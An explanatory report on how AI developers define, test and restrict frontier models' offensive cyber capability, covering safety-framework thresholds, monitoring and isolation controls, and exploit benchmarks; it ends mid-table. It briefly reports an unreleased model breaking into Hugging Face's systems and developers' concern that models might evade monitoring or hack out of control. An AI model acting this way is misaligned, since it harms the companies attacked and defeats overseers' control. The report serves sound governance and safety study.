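# Offensive cyber capability in frontier AI models: how it is defined, measured and judged serious enough to restrict

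## What offensive cyber capability is, and why AI developers test for it

Offensive cyber capability is an AI model's ability to find flaws in software, turn those flaws into working attacks, or break into computer systems. AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic test their strongest models for it, and some government institutes also test for it. Developers can use the results to decide who gets access to a model. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to about fifty organisations but did not release it to the general public, largely because of its skill at hacking, according to *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release*, an article in the technology newsletter Understanding AI.

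Most of these models are frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose models of their time, and hacking is only one of their abilities. A model that writes and repairs software well already has much of the knowledge an attacker needs. Developers also let these models work as agents that run programs, look at the results and choose the next step, so a capable model can carry out an attack as well as advise on one.

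### An intrusion, stage by stage

An attacker might break into a wholesaler with thirty employees through the remote-access program that staff use to work from home. If that program contains a mistake that lets outsiders in, it has a vulnerability, which is a flaw that someone can use to make software do what its owner did not permit. The attacker also needs an exploit, which is working code or a procedure that makes use of the vulnerability. Running the exploit could give the attacker control of a computer in the sales office.

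At first, the attacker has only the same rights on that computer as the clerk who uses it. The next stage is gaining privileges, in which the attacker uses another flaw, this time in the operating system, to get an administrator's control of the machine. The attacker then moves between machines, from the sales office to the server that holds the customer accounts and the backups. The final stage is carrying out the goal of the attack, which here means copying the customer files, locking the originals and demanding money.

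Whether the exploit works depends partly on whether the target has installed a fix for the flaw. If the makers of the remote-access program learned of the flaw in March and published a fix that month, a customer who put off installing it until June would be exposed in the meantime. If the makers don't know about the flaw, there is no fix, and even customers who install every update promptly are exposed. A vulnerability that the software's maintainers don't know about is called a zero-day.

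Understanding AI describes a 27-year-old zero-day that Mythos Preview found in OpenBSD, an operating system whose makers pride themselves on security. The flaw let an attacker crash a machine remotely. Anthropic spent about $20,000 on computing for the thousand runs that found this flaw and several others. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model found flaws that let a user with no permissions take complete control of a machine, the "gaining privileges" stage of the wholesaler's story. It often had to combine two to four flaws to do so, because most Linux vulnerabilities are of little use alone.

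The wholesaler is an easy target. A hardened target, such as a current browser or operating system, has up-to-date, layered defences, so an attacker who breaks one layer still faces the next. Mythos Preview, for example, was good at writing exploits for the part of the Firefox browser that runs web pages' code, but Anthropic tested it only against that layer. None of those exploits would have let a website take over a visitor's computer.

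Finding a flaw, writing an exploit and running an intrusion are different skills, and some are scarcer than others. OpenAI first set out levels of cyber risk in its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023). It left vulnerability discovery out of the lowest level, reasoning that harm comes from building an exploit and using it against a target. OpenAI also said that attackers could already buy weaker capabilities cheaply, but that exploits against hardened platforms were scarce, as was the skill of executing an attack, which people generally learn from experience.

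The scarcity of skilled attackers has protected the wholesaler more than any software has. According to Understanding AI, for about twenty years a motivated and well-funded group could probably have broken into most systems, except the most hardened ones. But skilled people were expensive and layered protections made the work tedious, so attackers often did not bother. A model that does the tedious work cheaply weakens that deterrent. Developers therefore want to know whether a new model can do what only experts could do before, and whether it can carry out ordinary attacks so cheaply that small firms become worth attacking.

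### Dual use

An engineer working for the makers of the remote-access program would look for the same mistake as the attacker, in much the same way. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says that the capabilities that let a security team find and fix a vulnerability can also help a malicious actor exploit it. People in the field call such capabilities dual use.

Defenders also write exploits, often to prove that a flaw is real and to learn how urgently it needs repair. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, which announced a model for security work in November 2026, describes training it to "find and validate" exploitable vulnerabilities. According to OpenAI figures relayed in The Indian Express' *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with ‘Critical’ cybersecurity rating*, the company's researchers used the model to find 81 unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla, the browser's maker, classed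 as high severity. The model also helped them develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the core of Linux, 588 of them previously unknown. Mozilla has begun releasing fixes, and OpenAI has sent the Linux maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed repairs. A criminal group that had the same findings first could have used them for attacks.

An attacker can exploit a newly discovered flaw immediately, but a defender benefits only after the maintainers have written a fix and users have installed it. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, 99% of the thousands of flaws the model had found were still unfixed. Many people in security hope that defenders will benefit more than attackers in the long run, but attackers may have the advantage until then.

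Dual use also makes the capability hard to restrict. Removing it entirely would take it away from the people who repair software, so developers mostly restrict who may use it and for what. Anthropic's generally available models block most cyber work. The company acknowledges that these blocks sometimes catch harmless programming, and it lets vetted security professionals do more. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes selective access as the strategy leading developers are converging on, and notes that it lets them keep selling the models.

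### Safety frameworks, thresholds and safeguards

A developer that waited until a model was finished to decide how much hacking ability is too much would already have a product ready to sell. To avoid this, the industry adopted safety frameworks, which are published policies on which capabilities call for which safeguards. Companies use different names for them, including "preparedness framework", "responsible scaling policy" and "frontier safety framework".

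A capability threshold describes a level of ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. A safeguard is any measure that makes harm less likely. Some safeguards are meant to stop people from stealing the model's files or running it outside the developer's control. To govern the model's use, the developer also trains it to refuse certain requests, filters its inputs and outputs, and watches for suspicious accounts.

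If tests show that a model has the ability a threshold describes, the developer must have the matching safeguard in place before going further. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds in each area of risk. OpenAI promises adequate safeguards before releasing a model that reaches the lower threshold, High. If a model reaches the higher threshold, Critical, OpenAI also promises safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model, because such a model could do harm from inside the company.

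The "if" is meant to stand for an amount of danger, but the frameworks define that amount poorly. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve companies' policies on 65 criteria taken largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It argues that a company should first state the greatest risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity of harm, and then derive its thresholds from that figure. None of the twelve reached 25% on this point, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them in measurable terms. Overall scores ran from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. The scores cover only written policies, which may differ from what companies do, and they hold a young field to the standards of older ones. Still, outsiders can check a company's decisions only against its written policy.

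The wording has also begun to matter in law. Developers of the most powerful models can show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act by signing a code of practice that requires a framework. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish a framework and, as Stelling and colleagues note, allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework. It is not yet clear exactly what counts as a violation.

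### How cyber joined the list

In 2019, well before hacking by AI was a major concern, OpenAI at first released only a weaker version of GPT-2 because it feared that people would use the larger versions to produce plausible misinformation on a large scale. That fear proved exaggerated. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports in its survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that companies began to publish safety frameworks in September 2023.

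OpenAI's first framework followed on 18 December 2023 and listed cybersecurity first among its four categories. The others were chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and "model autonomy", which covered a model's ability to copy itself and to do AI research. OpenAI described the list as the smallest set of "tripwires" that would cover every catastrophic scenario it could reasonably envision, and it called its levels speculative. In cybersecurity, OpenAI feared that one person with exploits for all software could attack military or industrial systems, or OpenAI's own computers.

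The mention of the developer's own computers helps explain why hacking is grouped with pathogens and automated research. Someone who broke into those computers could steal a model and run it without safeguards. In 2025, OpenAI added that a model able to evade its monitoring and act alone for long periods could undermine the company's control over all the other risks.

Governments backed the frameworks but did not single out cyber, which the frameworks cover mainly because the companies chose to include it. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, among them Amazon, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and China's Zhipu, agreed to publish frameworks before the next summit. They also agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and, in the extreme case, not to develop or release a model. Four more companies had joined by March 2025, when METR counted twelve published frameworks. The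 text of the commitments, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), mentions cybersecurity only as something the companies should invest in to protect their unreleased models. When 27 nations promised at the same summit to work on shared thresholds, the UK government, in *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, gave biological and chemical weapons as the example.

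The 2025 revision of OpenAI's policy sets five criteria that a category must meet to stay on such a list: the capability must have a plausible path to severe harm, it must be measurable, the harm must be severe, nobody could have caused the harm in the same way with the tools of 2021, and the harm must be either immediate or irreversible. The revision removed persuasion from the list and kept cyber, biological and chemical weapons, and AI self-improvement. Cyber fits the last criterion less well than disease does, because a company can patch its software and restore its files after an attack, while an epidemic can't be undone. Cyber still qualifies because a successful attack on a target such as an industrial plant does its damage at once.

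In April 2025, OpenAI judged that even its best models, without any safeguards, could not yet pose severe cyber risks. Between August and November 2025, its models' score on capture-the-flag challenges, security exercises in which the contestant must break into a prepared system, rose from 27% to 76%. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* reports those figures and says the company responded by planning as though every new model might reach High. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical for a coming model, Astra.

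By late 2026 OpenAI had rated at least three models Critical for cyber capability: GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Cyber. GPT-6.1 Terra was on sale to ordinary subscribers, with protections, for work such as entering invoices, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI’s Critical cyber threshold* (2026). Only vetted customers could use GPT-6 Cyber. Anthropic likewise restricted *Claude Mythos 5.2* to vetted organisations. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in an essay that it had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" until it could improve the classifiers that detect misuse (quoted in Johnson, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026).

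### Capability, harm and the end of the world

What a model can do, how much harm would follow, and whether that harm could end civilisation are three separate questions. This is why a company can sell a "Critical" model for invoice work without contradicting itself.

A Critical rating describes only what the model can do. Finding the 81 Firefox flaws takes the same capability whether Mozilla's engineers or an extortion gang learn of them first, but the harm is close to nothing in the first case and possibly large in the second. Harm depends on who has access, how many of them try to attack, how often they succeed and how much damage each success does to the victim. Safeguards can greatly reduce that harm without changing the model's underlying ability.

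Harm can also be very large without threatening humanity's survival. If attackers did to ten thousand firms in one month what they did to the garden-tool wholesaler, the losses would be a national emergency, but the country would recover. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or permanent collapse. The industry sometimes uses one term for both kinds of harm. In 2023 OpenAI defined catastrophic risk as one that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or the severe harm or death of many people, and added that this "includes, but is not limited to, existential risk".

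A risk of thousands of deaths is reason enough to withhold a product, even if the product doesn't threaten human survival. Some people miss this distinction and take a "Critical" rating to mean that a model could end humanity. Others dismiss the rating as publicity because no global catastrophe followed the model's sale.

The developer first sets a threshold, measures the model's ability and decides whether the model has crossed the threshold. It then estimates the harm that would follow and judges how severe that harm would be, from serious to world-ending, including the case in which the model itself starts the attack. The developer can choose who may use the model only after these steps, and can later check whether the choice was right. Anyone checking the developer's judgement has to follow the same order.

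## Writing the threshold: how developers define dangerous cyber capability

A developer could base its threshold on the computing power used to train a model, what the model can do, the attacks it would make possible, or the risk it would add. Computing power is the easiest to measure, but using more of it does not always make a model more dangerous. Added risk is what people care about, but it is very hard to estimate before anyone has used the model. Most developers define their thresholds by what a model can do, according to *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers. The Forum found that most of its members' thresholds are based on two scenarios, one in which a model lets people with little training carry out sophisticated attacks and one in which a model carries out a whole attack without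 human help.

The wording still differs widely between companies. In the table below, the OpenAI rows summarize the 2025 Preparedness Framework. The Google row comes from version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which also governs the models of Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory. The Amazon and Meta rows follow the wording the Forum published in February 2026. The last row comes from xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) and describes a refusal rule rather than a capability threshold.

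| Developer and level | Condition, condensed | What it depends on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, High | Removes what limits the scale of cyber operations, for example by carrying out whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" automatically, or by automatically finding and exploiting "operationally relevant" vulnerabilities | Ability |
| OpenAI, Critical | With tools but no human help, builds working zero-day exploits of every severity for "many hardened real-world critical systems", or plans and carries out novel attacks on hardened targets from a general goal | Ability |
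| Google, Cyber uplift level 1 | Gives "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale" | Added harm |
| Meta, Cyber 1 | Automatically compromises a corporate-scale network protected by best practice | Ability |
| Meta, Cyber 2 | Automatically finds and reliably exploits critical zero-days in popular, well-secured software before defenders can find and patch them | Ability, compared with defenders' speed |
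| Meta, Cyber 3 | Widespread economic damage through fraud and scams at scale | Harm |
| Amazon | Gives a moderately skilled person material uplift, beyond public research and tools, in finding valuable new vulnerabilities and automating their exploitation | Ability, compared with existing tools |
| xAI, Grok 4 Fast | Training to refuse requests that lower the barriers to developing cyber weapons | Behaviour |

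The Forum classes Google's threshold as a capability threshold and all three of Meta's as outcome thresholds, but the wording of Google's threshold and Meta's Cyber 1 suggests the reverse. An evaluator could test Cyber 1 by building a well-protected company network and having the model attack it. A test like that couldn't establish whether a model adds "expected harm at severe scale", as Google's threshold requires, because that depends on who would use the model and what they could already do without it. Anyone checking a company's decision should therefore rely on the threshold's wording rather than the Forum's label.

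xAI's rule covers what the model agrees to do. A model could refuse every dangerous request in a test and still have the ability, which would matter if someone stole it or found a way round the refusals.

### OpenAI's High level, phrase by phrase

OpenAI rates abilities High if they significantly increase existing dangers. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". A bottleneck is anything that stops an attacker from hitting more victims, such as the tedious expert work that has kept attackers away from the wholesaler. OpenAI gives two examples of how a model could remove one.

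The first example is automating whole operations "against reasonably hardened targets". OpenAI doesn't define "reasonably hardened". The wholesaler, which installed an update three months late, surely falls short of it, while a firm that installs updates within days and watches its network for intruders probably meets it. Most firms lie in between, so whoever chooses the test target partly decides how hard the threshold is to reach. Meta's wording is more helpful here because it gives the example of a network that is fully patched and protected by multi-factor authentication, so a password alone is not enough to log in. Even that example will become outdated, and the Forum admits that the industry has little agreement on what counts as best practice in security.

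OpenAI's term "end-to-end", meaning a whole operation, is similarly imprecise. If a person gives the model a stolen password and the model does everything else, evaluators might disagree about whether the operation was automated end-to-end.

The second example is automating "the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities". The model must do both, so one that only finds flaws doesn't qualify under this example. "Operationally relevant" presumably means that an attacker could use the flaw in a real operation, but that depends on the operation. The OpenBSD flaw that Mythos Preview found lets an attacker crash a machine, which is useful for taking a service offline but almost no use to a gang that wants customer files. Mythos Preview's Firefox exploits got through one layer of the browser's defences, so they would be relevant only to an attacker who could also get through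 the others.

OpenAI's definition also leaves out reliability and cost. A model that breaks into a target once in a hundred attempts, at a total cost of $20,000, has in some sense automated the operation. Whether it has removed a bottleneck depends on what a human expert would have charged for the same job.

OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with California's law and the European code of practice, repeats most of this wording under the name Tier 2. It adds that the model gives "substantial capability uplift to small organizations". It also lists signs that a model has reached the tier, including technical novelty, long stealthy campaigns, and enough consistency to scale up damage or avoid discovery. OpenAI calls the tiers "measurable thresholds", but the framework's descriptions of the cyber tiers contain no numbers.

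The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the High threshold "sounds pretty vague" and that it requires automation, when a model might make human attackers far more effective well before it could replace them. The second objection is partly right. OpenAI's definition includes the phrase "including by automating", so a model could in principle count as High by removing a bottleneck in some other way. But both of OpenAI's examples are about automation, and an evaluator who tests only what they describe would miss a model that lets one skilled person do the work of twenty.

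### The Critical level

The High threshold covers models that could lead to more attacks of the kinds that already happen. The Critical threshold covers models that could create "a qualitatively new threat vector for severe harm with no ready precedent". A model can reach Critical in either of two ways.

The first is to break into "many hardened real-world critical systems" by building working exploits for zero-days "of all severity levels". The model must do this "without human intervention". "All severity levels" is best read to mean that the model's range must extend to the worst flaws. Read literally, it would exclude a model that found only the most dangerous flaws and ignored the trivial ones, which OpenAI can hardly mean.

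"Many" could mean five systems or five hundred. "Real-world" is clearer, since it implies that success in exercises built for testing is not enough. "Critical systems" might mean the computers that run a power station, or any software that many people depend on. A model that could break every current browser but had never been tried on industrial equipment could qualify under the broader meaning but would not under the narrower one.

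"Without human intervention" is probably the hardest phrase to apply. People choose the target, install the tools and start the run in every test, so OpenAI must mean something narrower, perhaps that nobody corrects the model or points it towards the flaw once it has begun. The meaning needs spelling out because people and the model worked together on the results that OpenAI announced for GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI said that its researchers used the model to find the Firefox flaws and that it "helped" develop the Linux exploits, but readers can't tell from the totals how much the people did.

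The second way for a model to reach Critical is to devise "novel strategies for cyberattacks" on hardened targets and carry them out from start to finish, given only a general goal such as "get the customer files from this company". "Novel" is hard to apply because most human attackers recombine known methods, and a new combination could count as a novel strategy or as ordinary competence. OpenAI gives two examples of novelty, which are zero-days (previously unknown vulnerabilities) and new methods of command and control, the means by which an attacker communicates with machines they already control. OpenAI says such operations are the most serious because they are unpredictable and scarce.

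When OpenAI designated Astra as its first Critical model in September 2026, it explained the level in plainer language. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the rating means that Astra, given suitable tools and access, can discover unknown flaws in "many well-protected systems" and work out how to exploit them without "a person guiding each step". This description is easier to satisfy than the formal threshold. It replaces "critical systems" with "well-protected systems", drops the severity levels, and allows occasional human help, which the original ruled out. A one-sentence public explanation doesn't replace the formal threshold, but it probably shows how OpenAI interprets it, so someone checking the decision should ask which version the evaluators applied.

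The forum post that called High vague also said that Critical "sounds extremely high". OpenAI rated a model Critical less than a year and a half after publishing the wording. Models improved very quickly in that time, so the rating alone doesn't show that OpenAI relaxed its interpretation. OpenAI was still using both levels in November 2026, when it rated GPT-6 Cyber as Critical. It had rated the predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber, as High, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating*.

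### What each level triggers

The High threshold mainly restricts deployment. Before releasing a High model to outsiders, OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse that meet its High standard. It must also protect the model's files from theft during development. Before using the model internally on a large scale, it must have safeguards against misalignment, which means the model pursuing something its developers did not intend. The rule on internal use addresses OpenAI's concern that a model could evade its monitoring.

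At the Critical threshold, OpenAI must also "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. It must meet that standard too, because the framework elsewhere requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development. The halt instruction alone would let work resume once the safeguards and controls were specified.

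In April 2025 OpenAI had no Critical models, and it expected to update the framework before it had one. On 18 August 2026, eleven days after OpenAI said it could not rule out Critical for Astra, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewrite was still in progress. OpenAI therefore had to work out what Critical required when it already had a model that might have reached that level.

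OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company required its strictest security for all work involving Astra, including stronger isolation for programs that run code written by the model. Some training and testing of Astra already met the new requirements and went ahead. A significant number of other jobs stayed paused until engineers could move them to safer environments, and safety research had priority. OpenAI also began to monitor every use of Astra with tools, including uses outside training and evaluation. If the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

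So the "halt" was partial and varied from job to job. OpenAI stopped one kind of training, reinforcement learning, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. How much of this the threshold caused is hard to say, because OpenAI attributes the slowdown both to the evidence about Astra and to an incident in which another of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

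In November OpenAI published a fuller set of safeguards for research, internal use and external release. According to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI trains models in an environment with no internet connection, and work stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. For research jobs, OpenAI can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to do so.

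Google's cyber threshold restricts work inside the company much less than OpenAI's does. Google requires measures against misuse only for external deployment, and says that background checks and access restrictions already deal with the risk of misuse by its own staff. It recommends protecting the model's files to "Security level 2+", a standard that includes measures against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. Google accepts that state attackers might want such a model, but argues that stronger protection probably isn't worth the lost innovation, since society could respond to a theft with automated defence. Google's cyber threshold doesn't cover OpenAI's worry that a model could hack its way out of the developer's control, although a separate part of Google's framework addresses misalignment.

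Both companies may relax their safeguards if a competitor's are weaker. OpenAI may do so if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection, provided that the change doesn't meaningfully increase overall risk, that OpenAI announces it, and that its safeguards remain stronger than the competitor's. Google may take into account that similar models are already public with few protections, in which case its own release adds little risk. This reasoning is sound for a single release, but if every developer applied it in turn, the least careful one could set the standard for the industry. That is presumably why OpenAI requires its safeguards to remain stronger than the competitor's.

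### Anthropic's policy without a cyber threshold

Anthropic, which withheld Mythos Preview from the public, has no cyber threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Version 2.2, which took effect in May 2025, named "Cyber Operations" as a capability to investigate. It described this as the ability to significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive attacks, for example by discovering chains of zero-day exploits or orchestrating large intrusions that are hard to detect. The Frontier Model Forum lists this description among its members' thresholds, but Anthropic did not commit to particular safeguards once a model had the capability, so it did not work as a threshold.

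Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, a complete rewrite, took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the cyber category. The threshold table in version 3.4, from July 2026, has no row for cyber either, and Anthropic's public notes on the versions in between do not mention cyber (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic also publishes a compliance framework for California's SB-53, so the policy is not the only document that binds it.

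In version 3.1 of its policy, dated 2 April 2026, Anthropic made it clearer that it may take measures such as pausing development whenever it thinks them appropriate, even if the policy doesn't require them. It restricted Mythos Preview the same month. Evidently, a company can hold back a model for its hacking ability without having written down in advance how much ability is too much.

This approach lets Anthropic respond to dangers that nobody foresaw when the policy was written, without having to argue about whether a browser is a "critical system". But it also makes Anthropic's decisions harder for outsiders to check. They can compare OpenAI's decision on Astra with OpenAI's own text and say that the company read it too loosely or too strictly. Anthropic's policy has no equivalent text for judging the decision on Mythos Preview, and customers and competitors can't predict from it how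 Anthropic will treat the next model.

### What the model can do, or the harm it would add

A developer that writes a threshold must define it by either what the model can do or the harm that would follow. The same model can cross one kind of threshold without crossing the other.

Suppose a model reads the code of a remote-access program like the wholesaler's, finds an unknown flaw and writes a working exploit in eight attempts out of ten, without human help. An evaluator would have good reason to rate it High under OpenAI's wording, because it automates both finding and exploiting vulnerabilities that attackers could use.

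Google's wording requires an estimate of the harm the model would add. Suppose, with invented figures, that criminals now carry out 1,000 successful attacks a year on firms like the wholesaler, at an average loss of $200,000. Suppose also that the gangs already have plenty of exploits and are limited by the slow work of negotiating with victims and laundering the money. Cheaper exploits might then lead to 100 more successful attacks a year, adding $20 million in harm (100 × $200,000). If the developer treats $1 billion a year as severe, the model is far below the threshold.

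If the gangs were limited by a lack of exploits, the same model might lead to 5,000 more attacks and $1 billion in added harm. The model would then cross the threshold with the same test score, because the estimate of harm depends on what the gangs are assumed to lack.

Something close to the first version has happened at Google. The company sets "alert thresholds", based on test results and expert opinion, to warn that a model may soon reach the real threshold. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the cyber alert threshold but did not provide the uplift that the real one requires, according to Google's model card, as reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*. The same was true of its predecessor, Gemini 3 Pro. Google continued to apply protections anyway. An alert threshold is only an early warning, so the parallel with OpenAI's High is loose, but the case shows that Google separates strong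 results from added harm in practice.

A threshold that describes an ability can be tested. An evaluator can run the test before release and repeat it on the next model, and an outside institute can check the result, all without guessing how many criminals there are. But an ability is only a stand-in for danger, so a developer may restrict a model that gives attackers nothing they lacked, or release one that helps them in a way the tests did not cover. The meaning of such a threshold also changes over time. The Frontier Model Forum points out that an advanced capability today may be routine defensive practice later. Similarly, "reasonably hardened" will describe a different network in 2028 from the one it described in 2025.

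Defining the threshold by added harm avoids these errors if the estimate is good, because it accounts for what attackers already have and how quickly defenders can respond. Google tries to make the estimate manageable by looking at costs. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* says its cyber work focuses on how much a model, built into a larger AI system, could reduce the cost of high-impact attacks. Cost is easier to study than harm, but the developer still has to predict what attackers would do with the savings. The developer also wants to sell the model, and outsiders who disagree have no test they can run to check its prediction. Google acknowledges that its assessments will often be partly subjective.

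An estimate of added harm also needs a starting point. Google compares its model with a world that has no generative AI. Amazon compares its model with other publicly available research and tools, which could include other companies' AI models, so its starting point moves as these improve. If each new model is only slightly better than the last public one, none of them counts as giving material uplift, even if the whole series has made attacks ten times cheaper. Google's fixed comparison prevents this, although Google does consider competitors' models when it decides whether its protections are sufficient.

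Most thresholds also assume a particular attacker. Amazon specifies someone with roughly an undergraduate's knowledge of hacking. The Forum notes that the frameworks mostly focus on low-skilled attackers and generally set no thresholds for the most capable groups, which may gain less from a model but could do the most damage with it. It also leaves open whether a little help to thousands of novices should count the same as a lot of help to one group. An evaluator can largely avoid these questions under an ability threshold like OpenAI's, but the answers could change the result under a harm threshold.

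For most developers, a model's ability seems a better trigger for restrictions than an estimate of harm, because a trigger has to work before anyone knows what attackers will do. The estimate is more useful afterwards, when the developer decides how strict the restrictions should be. Google's alert thresholds come close to this arrangement. Their weakness is that Google may move an alert if it judges that the model that set it off is still far from the real threshold and poses acceptable risks. That is reasonable when the original alert was too sensitive, but moving it after every strong model would make it useless.

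Google's most recent full assessment, the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026), includes a separate cyber assessment against the threshold. The blogger thezvi writes in *Gemini 4 Argon* that the summary of Google's safety assessment "cannot rule out various thresholds", but that phrase alone doesn't show whether cyber is one of them.

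## Measuring the capability: benchmarks and simulated networks

A threshold such as OpenAI's High is useful only if evaluators can test whether a model has the ability it describes. They use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks, and cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for the model to attack. The tests differ mainly in how much of a real intrusion they cover. The simplest contain a single planted security flaw, while the most realistic have the model work alone for many hours in an imitation of a company's network.

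### Security puzzles

In a capture-the-flag challenge, evaluators give the model a small program or website that contains a deliberate flaw. Exploiting the flaw reveals a secret string of text, called the flag, and the model succeeds if it submits that string. Nobody has to judge the quality of the model's work, so the challenges take little effort to run and the results are hard to dispute.

Cybench is a collection of 40 such puzzles that several companies have used. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) puts the top score at about 93% and rejects Cybench as an indicator of risk because it is saturated, meaning that scores are so close to the maximum that a better model could hardly score higher. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that often tests models before release, has its own puzzles, graded by difficulty. No model could solve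 the expert-level ones before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview solved them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

A high score shows that the model recognises common kinds of mistake and can exploit them in a small program. In the wholesaler's case, that is like giving the attacker only the faulty part of the remote-access program. A real attacker has to find the mistake in a large program and then carry out the rest of the intrusion. Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers, says in *CyScenarioBench* that models often do well on individual tasks but fail when they have to order the tasks or recover from their own errors. Irregular argues that tests of single tasks therefore underestimate the risk of real operations. But a test that hides these failures should overstate what the model could do in a real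 attack.

### Reproducing known flaws

CyberGym contains 1,507 tasks drawn from real software. In each task, the model gets a program's code and a description of a known flaw, and must produce an input that triggers the flaw. In June 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 85.6%, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 scored 83.8% and the ordinary GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*.

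Anterola and colleagues, writing a month later, give the top score on the full set as about 20% and describe CyberGym as unsaturated. That score comes from the 2025 paper that introduced the benchmark, so it describes older models. Anterola and colleagues also say that OpenAI used only a subset of the tasks and its own harness, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions and records the result, so it is unclear how much of the difference between the two scores reflects progress. For the strongest models, at least in OpenAI's setup, CyberGym looks close to saturated.

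Even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model can discover a flaw or use it in an attack. The evaluators describe the flaw to the model, and an input that merely crashes the program can be enough to succeed.

### Building exploits

In ExploitBench, a model must turn a known vulnerability into a working exploit. According to OpenAI figures relayed by the security company Penligent, GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's general-purpose model before Astra, scored 78.5% on the public version, and Astra scored 100%.

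There are two problems with a perfect score. The first is saturation, since Astra's successor can't score higher even if it is more capable. The second is contamination, which happens when a test's problems or their solutions were in the model's training data. Researchers often publish detailed accounts of a flaw once the software's maintainers have fixed it, so a model that appears to work out an exploit may be reproducing a published one.

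OpenAI suspected contamination, so it assembled a new set of 20 serious flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code, all made public between June and August 2026. Astra still took control of the program much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, while producing far less text. It also found two zero-days and used them in an exploit, although the task required only the known flaw.

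noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 39.0% on the fresh set. With one pass-or-fail attempt at each of the 20 flaws, the score would be a multiple of 5%, so the figure must average repeated attempts or include partial credit. Memory may not account for all of the other 61 points, because the new flaws may also have been harder to exploit. To separate the two causes, OpenAI would need old and new flaws of matching difficulty. The 39% score is the better guide to how Astra would handle a flaw published last week, though it covers only one piece of software. The fresh set will also stop testing later models on unfamiliar flaws once accounts of those flaws enter their training data.

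*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) is broader, covering 898 real vulnerabilities: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system. For each one, the model gets the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, but not the fix. It then attacks a copy of the program running on a separate machine. To succeed, it must retrieve a flag it can reach only by running code with rights it should not have. An AI judge then reads the record of the attempt to check that the model used the intended flaw and did not copy a published exploit. Human experts also judged a sample of 58 attempts. One AI judge agreed with them on all 58, and another agreed on 56.

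In the main runs, the models had two hours and one attempt per task, and the researchers switched off standard defences such as the random placement of a program in memory. Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 120, while most other models solved 15 or fewer. When the researchers switched the defences on and had each model repeat the tasks it had solved, Mythos Preview solved 45 of its 157 and GPT-5.5 solved 21 of its 120. The headline score therefore reflects a model's understanding of flaws more than its chances against a well-configured machine. Even with the defences on, the targets were isolated programs and kernels, without the further layers of defence in a complete browser.

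The score also leaves out some real successes. Mythos Preview captured 226 flags, but 69 of them through a different flaw from the one in the task. GPT-5.5 did this 90 times. Wang and colleagues exclude these cases because they want to compare models on the same flaw, which is sensible for a benchmark. But a model that gives up on the flaw it was given and finds an easier one has shown an additional skill, which is relevant to judging how dangerous it is.

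Later ExploitGym scores are much higher, as the table shows.

| When and where | Model | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
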